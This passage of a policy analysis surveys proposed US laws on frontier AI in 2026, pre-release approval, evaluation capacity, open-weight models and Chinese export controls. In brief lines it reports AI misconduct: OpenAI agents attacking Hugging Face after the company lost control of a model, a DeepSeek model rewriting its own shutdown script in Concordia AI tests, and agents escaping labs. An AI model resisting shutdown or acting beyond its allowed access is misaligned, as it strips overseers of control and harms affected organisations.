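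The bill has three tiers of requirements. Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must report serious incidents, and must publish a report on each new model before or at release. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending must hire an "independent verification organization", a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department.

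The auditor would check whether the developer follows its own framework, even a bad one, while the assessor would judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The assessor would have to report at least every six months and tell the government within 72 hours if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk.

This second check would be the closest thing to a safety standard in any American law on frontier models. Unlike the risk thresholds that Wasil and colleagues propose, it would require the assessor to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. On a simple calculation, a model that would bring $20 billion in benefits would pass despite a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, because its expected damage would be $1 billion. That chance of disaster is 100 times the strictest sample threshold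 given earlier. The bill leaves assessors to propose their own methods, however, and an assessor might choose one that gives more weight to the worst outcomes.

The bill does not tie these assessments to particular releases, so a developer could launch a model the week after one report and wait nearly six months for the next. The assessments would also start late, because the largest developers would have up to a year to hire an assessor after the first suitable one was licensed.

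A company must meet both the revenue and the spending test to reach a higher tier. One that had spent $5 billion on research but sold nothing would need neither a framework nor an audit, and it would publish no report until it released something. Anthropic's draft avoids this gap by covering large-model developers with either more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending, according to Baker Botts.

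The bill also makes it hard to keep the computing threshold up to date as algorithms improve. Officials would have to review it every two years but could only raise it, so Congress would have to pass another law to cover dangerous models trained with less computing power. The bill does count computing power used to refine a model after its main training run toward the threshold.

The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders suspending or restricting a model's development, internal use or release. OpenAI would also have had to report the Hugging Face incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that it had lost control of a model. The AI Kill Switch Act would not have covered that incident because it does not extend to internal use.

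The Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days after making a preliminary finding, normally with notice to the developer. A final order would require a full written finding and last 90 days, so the two orders together could stop a model for up to 135 days. The Secretary would have to make a new finding to extend the stop; otherwise, the order would lapse and the developer could proceed.

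At a hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, so the government bears the burden of proof, though it may not be a heavy one. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this includes a risk that exists now even if the harm might come much later. A court could overturn a final order only on limited grounds, such as that it was arbitrary or unlawful.

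The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone knowingly acting with them. It would also cover later models the developer trained largely on the suspended model's outputs.

These orders would become the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The bill would therefore limit the government's power as well as add to it. An administration that wanted to avoid the hearings might still claim other grounds, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival.

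### Who has to act first?

The bills differ most in what happens when officials are slow or unsure. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, which he introduced on November 10 with the New York Republican Mike Lawler, would require every covered developer to submit its model and documents and wait for a review before the first release, and again before releasing a substantially modified version. MeriTalk reports that release would generally depend on carrying out the NSA's recommendations. This would give officials the power to refuse a release, but only during the 30 or 60 days allowed for the review. If the review took longer, the model could go on sale.

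The deadline protects developers from endless delay, but if an understaffed agency missed it, a developer could release a model nobody had shown to be safe. The review covers serious cyber threats and chemical, biological and radiological weapons, but not loss of control. Gottheimer wants the government to do the testing because outside organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances. An older bill by the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would give the job to the Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

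Under Anthropic's draft, officials would need a judge's order before they could stop a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would act first and a court would review the decision afterwards. Going to a judge first offers better protection against an official who wants to punish a company for political reasons, but it would also delay the government. The attack on Hugging Face ended within days, and a department might need that long just to prepare its case.

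Only the Commerce Department could ask for such an order, and the draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this clause, since the government had used export controls against Anthropic's models a few months earlier. The clause could still be good policy, because the government's action in June was hard to predict and the government never made its reasons public. Anthropic has promised to revise the draft, so its terms may change.

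OpenAI has been less specific about who should have the power to stop a model. Reuters reported that the company called for mandatory national safety rules in September. OpenAI's November proposal for capability thresholds left open how they would be enforced.

Senate negotiators were considering a middle course. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), their draft would let the government block certain unsafe models and let the company challenge the decision in federal court. It would also create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, had not settled how much power the government would hold or who would run the tests, and they had published no text by mid-September.

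The AI Kill Switch Act would apply later still, after an incident. The developer would have to report the incident within 15 days, and Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. If each new model counts as a new system, the most advanced models would be exempt during their first months on the market because they would have no revenue from the previous year.

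### A ban that depends on definitions

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would prohibit the release of superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until Congress sets up a federal agency to protect the public.

According to Crowell & Moring, the bill defines superintelligence by abilities that include speeding up AI research, getting into secured systems without authorisation, and continuing to operate when a person tries to shut the system down. Existing models already do the first two to some extent. The ban could therefore cover most frontier models if meeting one criterion were enough, but it might affect nothing on sale today if a system had to meet them all. The pause might matter more in the short term, because it would apply to advanced development generally and last until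 legislators created the agency.

Crowell & Moring also reports that Representative Ro Khanna plans a narrower bill. It would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, until Congress puts a list of safeguards in place. Employees who deployed unauthorised systems or disabled the safeguards could face criminal penalties.

### Congress in December 2026

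No bill requiring safety evidence for frontier models has passed either chamber. The FRONTIER Act, the American AI Security Act and the AI Kill Switch Act are all in House committees. They will expire when this Congress ends on January 3, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Ted Lieu, the California Democrat behind the AI Kill Switch Act, wants it passed before then.

Democrats won both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) puts their coming majorities at no fewer than 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will control the committees, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so they would need four Republicans there. Trump's June order rejected mandatory licensing. If he vetoed a bill, overriding him with every member voting would take about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

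The hardest dispute is over whether federal law should override state law. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, and Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. Obernolte argues that developers need clear rules, and the sponsors wanted to avoid differing state laws. The June draft would have overridden state laws on model development for three years in exchange for audits twice a year, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed the override.

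His objection has become stronger since the election, because Democrats no longer need to trade away state laws to get a hearing for a federal one. On November 19, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would override only weaker state rules and keep stricter ones. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, note that it would also add audits for recursive self-improvement. She had not published the new text by late November, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Without him, she could probably still pass the bill in the House, but she would have more trouble finding the Republican votes needed in the Senate.

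Maria Cantwell, the Democrat in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants independent auditors to verify that developers meet federal safeguards before they release a covered model, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. If a failed audit blocked the release, this would be close to an approval requirement, with private auditors deciding. But NIST would write the standards, and Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* praises that choice because NIST's guidance is usually voluntary. The plan can't be both an approval requirement and voluntary, and Cantwell has not yet published a bill that would settle which it is. Scott Wiener, a fellow Democrat who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, will join Congress in January and is now proposing federal safety standards with independent verification and fines.

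## What would required approval cost, and could one country do it alone?

Many people who oppose an approval requirement accept that frontier models are dangerous. They object that the requirement would delay useful models, protect the largest companies, tempt officials to abuse it and require more testing than the government can carry out. They also doubt that one country can hold its models back while others keep releasing theirs.

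### The price of waiting

When a regulator delays a model by a month, people go a month without its improvements over the previous one. They might include doctors, programmers, or a hospital's security staff trying to find flaws before an attacker does. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warned that reviews could make innovation "move at the speed of Washington, not Silicon Valley", as Carvao (2026) reports in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*. Arvind Krishna, the head of IBM, accepts reviews but wants them finished within "a few days or a few weeks".

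Suppose a new model would bring $24 billion a year more in benefits than the one it replaces, so that a 30-day delay costs about $2 billion, and that the review might prevent a disaster costing $1 trillion. The delay is worthwhile if the review lowers the probability of that disaster by more than 0.2 percentage points, since 0.2% of $1 trillion is $2 billion.

| Damage from the disaster | Cut needed to justify 30 days | Cut needed to justify 90 days |
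|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 2 percentage points | 6 percentage points |
| $1 trillion | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| $10 trillion | 0.02 | 0.06 |

These figures are invented, but they show how much the quality of the tests matters. If a review would prevent only half of disasters, a 30-day delay is worth its cost only if the model would have at least a 0.4 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster without the review.

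The calculation also raises a problem for supporters of very low risk thresholds. A 1 in 100,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster is an expected loss of $10 million, so removing that risk would justify less than four hours of delay. Anyone who would wait a month to remove it must believe that the damage would exceed $200 trillion, which is more than the world economy produces in a year, or that money is the wrong measure. Either belief is reasonable if the disaster is human extinction, but not if it is an expensive network failure.

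A regulator can reduce the drawbacks of required approval by letting defenders use a model first, as Sexton recommends. This takes preparation, because defenders can lack access even when no approval law is delaying it. IFP, a Washington think tank, notes that the federal agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos weeks after Anthropic released it to selected organisations.

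Models are already tested before release, so a required review wouldn't always delay release by its full length. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the US government, UK AISI and others spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. But a long review could still outlast the product. An early draft of Trump's June order gave the government up to 90 days with a model, and the final version cut this to 30. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, thinks the cut was probably an improvement because 90 days is longer than a product cycle.

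### Who can afford approval?

A safety case costs a small developer almost as much as it costs a large one. If the case and the outside tests cost $50 million, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1 percent of its revenue on them, but one with $200 million would spend a quarter. The leading companies might welcome the expense if it kept challengers out, which would leave customers with fewer suppliers.

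Legislators have tried to prevent this with the revenue and spending limits described in the last section, which reserve the heaviest duties for the largest developers. Companies above these limits can afford the tests. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) reports that investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion by the end of June. The cost of training a frontier model also keeps out far more start-ups than a $50 million review would.

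But these limits are based on a company's wealth, which is a poor guide to how dangerous its model is. It would be safer to test every model that might be dangerous and charge developers according to their revenue, with public money covering most of the cost for small developers.

Approval could also affect competition among customers. In June, at the government's request, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners the administration had approved. A bank that gets a powerful security tool months before its rivals has an advantage it didn't earn. Neil Chilson, a technology policy analyst whom Mowshowitz quotes, made a similar point about Trump's order. The order set no firm deadline for the government's advice on which partners may receive a model after the 30 days, and Chilson warned that officials could use this gap "to pick winners and losers".

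### An office that can say no

The directive against Fable 5 is an example of what critics fear. Anthropic says the letter it received on June 12 gave no details of the government's concern. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using the model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company switched it off for everyone. Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon, which had designated it a supply-chain risk after the two failed to renegotiate a contract. Sexton points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities but wasn't treated the same way.

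This doesn't prove that officials were punishing Anthropic. They had received a report about a particular weakness in its model, and they soon pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 as well. But because they published no reasons, outsiders couldn't tell whether they had acted on safety grounds or out of hostility.

A regulator could also use its power to influence what models say. It might hint that approval would come sooner if a chatbot spoke more favorably of the president. China's pre-launch test, described in the last section, already covers politics as well as safety. Carvao wants American reviews limited to clearly defined, high-risk capabilities so they don't expand into general licensing.

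A law could reduce these dangers. If it let officials consider only weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, they couldn't legally reject a model for its political answers. A deadline would stop them from blocking a model by never deciding. Court review would make them defend their reasons before a judge the president can't dismiss.

Each protection has limits. Automatic approval at the deadline could let a dangerous model through, and judges often defer to the government on national security. Most lawsuits also take longer than the 18 days that the restrictions on Fable 5 lasted, so the prospect of a court case may do more to discourage a bad order than to correct one.

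Secrecy would weaken all of these protections. Trump's order classifies the process for deciding which models it covers. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objects that researchers without security clearances may not know whether the model they are training is covered. The government has good reason to hide the test questions, because developers could train their models to pass, but it has much less reason to hide the threshold or the grounds for a decision.

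Officials could also approve a dangerous model as a favour to a friend. A company can sue if officials refuse its model, but nobody has as strong an incentive to challenge an approval. A law could therefore require officials to publish their reasons for approvals too, and let outside researchers ask for a second review.

Sexton argues that a government veto over releases is "already the status quo". If so, the risk of abuse is partly a reason to write the veto into law, so that courts can limit it. Anthropic took this position while objecting to the directive, writing that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also warned that developers could release almost nothing if one narrow way around a model's safeguards were enough reason to withdraw it.

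### Can the government run the tests?

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. Carvao adds that CAISI's work with Anthropic and OpenAI uncovered vulnerabilities that the companies later fixed. So even a small agency can be useful, but required approval would demand much more than this voluntary work. CAISI would have to examine every model the law covered, reach a verdict by a deadline and defend it in court. OpenAI alone introduced GPT-5.6 Sol in late June and GPT-6 Astra in September, and Chinese developers also release models worth testing.

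Estimates of what this would cost vary because they assume different tasks.

| Estimate or budget | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Congress's appropriation for 2026 | $10 million |
| The same, with part of a two-year federal loan | About $15 million |
| IFP's estimate for a limited agency | $26 million |
| The administration's request for 2027 | $27 million |
| IFP's estimate for a fully equipped agency | $84 million |
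| Sexton's recommended minimum | $100 million |
| IAPS's estimate for an expanded agency | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up |

The last estimate comes from IAPS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. All these sums are small compared with the cost of delay. In the example above, each day of waiting costs about $67 million, so a budget of $84 million would pay for itself if it shortened the year's reviews by a total of 30 hours.

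Money alone won't solve CAISI's problems. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the administration hired a director in April and fired him within days, and that his replacement resigned after a few months. IFP bases its estimates on a salary of about $195,000, well below what leading AI companies offer experienced researchers. In October the administration planned to move three of the agency's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Closer ties might bring the agency more influence and money, but would also make it easier for politicians to change its findings.

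Congress could instead license private evaluators, as the FRONTIER Act would. Private firms can pay higher salaries and expand faster, and several can work at once. The president would also have less influence over the test results. But under the current proposals the developer would pay the evaluator, and Sexton warns that badly designed rules could turn evaluators into "rubber stamps". An evaluator that fails a model may lose a customer to a more lenient competitor. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave top ratings to many bad mortgage securities whose issuers were paying them.

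The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) notes that AI safety claims still rely on tests run by the companies themselves or by evaluators they choose. It proposes an independent body to accredit evaluators and fund their work.

Some evidence suggests that changing who pays would help. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, economists randomly assigned pollution auditors to factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported pollution much more truthfully than those the factories chose and paid. AI evaluators could work under the same rules, although honesty won't help if they don't know how to test the model.

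### Models that anyone can download

A developer can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded its parameters. Those people can also remove the model's safeguards through further training and share the result. Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike, cited by Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, say hackers have used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries.

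Refusing to approve a closed model could give defenders a few months to prepare before similar abilities are free to download. Opponents argue that requiring approval for closed models is pointless because those abilities will be available so soon. If the gap between closed and downloadable models stays at the four to seven months that UK AISI estimated in 2026, a model with Astra's abilities could be available to download between January and April 2027.

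The objection is weaker against requiring approval for open-weight models. A country could let a developer first offer a new model through its own online service, then consider allowing it to publish the parameters after several months of monitored use. DeepSeek announced a policy with a similar distinction on December 3. A model it has approved for its online service needs separate approval before the company publishes the parameters, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

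A model's good record online wouldn't be enough to approve it for download, because the provider's filters may be hiding its behaviour. In tests by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12 percent of the time with the provider's filters and 40 percent of the time without them. An evaluator would need to test the version that people can download.

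DeepSeek will also compare each candidate with the strongest open-weight model and with leading closed ones. This raises the moving-baseline problem described earlier, because a company could justify each release by comparing it with the last one. Still, DeepSeek has good reasons to want open release. Researchers can inspect an open-weight model, and customers don't depend on one supplier, so a rule that blocked harmless models would sacrifice these benefits.

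### What if other countries release anyway?

The argument from foreign competition is probably the most influential in Washington. If American companies wait for permission, Chinese companies may take their customers, and hostile governments may get better tools than the people defending against them. According to The Straits Times, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that keeping American laboratories at the frontier is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. During the suspension of Fable 5, investors warned that the government was giving Chinese rivals time to catch up, according to IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out*.

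Bessent overstated the foreign threat when he said that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models (quoted in Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). The spies whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A faster American industry wouldn't have prevented either incident.

A check before release also reduces a country's lead less than the argument suggests. The developer can continue its research, use the model internally and share it with defenders while officials review it. The developer does lose revenue that could pay for the next model, but a later release may also slow competitors, who sometimes train their models on a rival's outputs. A check before training would set a country back more in a race, because it would delay the research itself.

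The United States also has some influence over foreign developers. It could apply the same requirement to any frontier model offered to American customers, wherever the developer is based, and companies that want those customers would have to comply. The government could enforce the rule against cloud services that host unapproved models, but it couldn't stop a determined person from downloading one. A smaller country would have less influence, since a developer might decide not to offer its model there.

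Few companies can train a frontier model, and most of the leading ones are in the United States or China. They depend on specialised chips from a small number of suppliers. Scholefield and colleagues cite research that calls computing power "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", meaning that authorities can find it, deny access to it, and count it. They propose a treaty that would require audits above a computing threshold. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause projects with unacceptable risks.

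Chips will give Washington less influence over China if China learns to make its own. Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it was still allowed to buy while it built up domestic production, though he thought it was "probably many years behind". On November 16 the Commerce Department tightened its limits again, including on chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. These controls may slow China's developers, but they also give Beijing a reason to suspect that American safety proposals are meant to slow them too.

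### What the US–China dialogue has produced

Trump and Xi set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents in September 2026, and the dialogue was due to continue by November (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The incident channel could be useful even between rivals. If AI agents escaped from an American laboratory and attacked a Chinese company, a quick message might keep Beijing from treating it as an attack by the US government.

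After meeting Xi in Shenzhen that month, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" and that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He ruled out rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", Frudd reports. Xi urged the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Xinhua's account, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

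These statements are friendlier than those either government was making a year earlier, but the dialogue has produced little else. By early December the two countries appeared to have published no common test, threshold or list of incidents to report. A threshold might be the easiest of these to agree on. The article that GCSP republished found that American, Chinese and South Korean documents all use reference points near 10²⁶ operations for the most advanced models. It would be harder to agree to let inspectors from one country verify what the other's companies are training.

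### How far China is restraining itself

Chinese policy in 2026 doesn't fit the prediction that China will release everything. In July, officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the country's best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The same month, Xi publicly encouraged open source but also called for "security and controllability". Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) concluded that Beijing hadn't yet decided how to balance the two.

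On October 16, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control list. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the proposal would ban the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26. The draft would ban the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks, and it could limit the overseas use of "world-leading" language models. Companies must already register before exporting any of the listed technologies.

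Registration hasn't ended open releases. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed it for models they planned to release openly and license abroad, according to an account affiliated with Chinese state media. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) adds that the draft rules wouldn't cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website or app. This makes some sense for safety, because the provider can still monitor those users and cut them off.

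Some companies have gone further. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their latest models, while Alibaba released the newest version of its main model, Qwen, without publishing its parameters. Z.ai published the parameters of GLM-5.3 in August, after carrying out security reviews and warning organisations about flaws in their systems.

Beijing may care more about keeping a strategic advantage than about protecting foreigners from Chinese models, and withholding parameters also helps Alibaba sell access. Either way, fewer attackers can download the model. But the proposed controls cover only exports, so a Chinese company could still use a dangerous model at home, and its agents might escape onto the internet that the rest of the world uses. The changes are also recent, and the companies could reverse them if an American rival released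 its own parameters or if the final rules were weaker than the draft.
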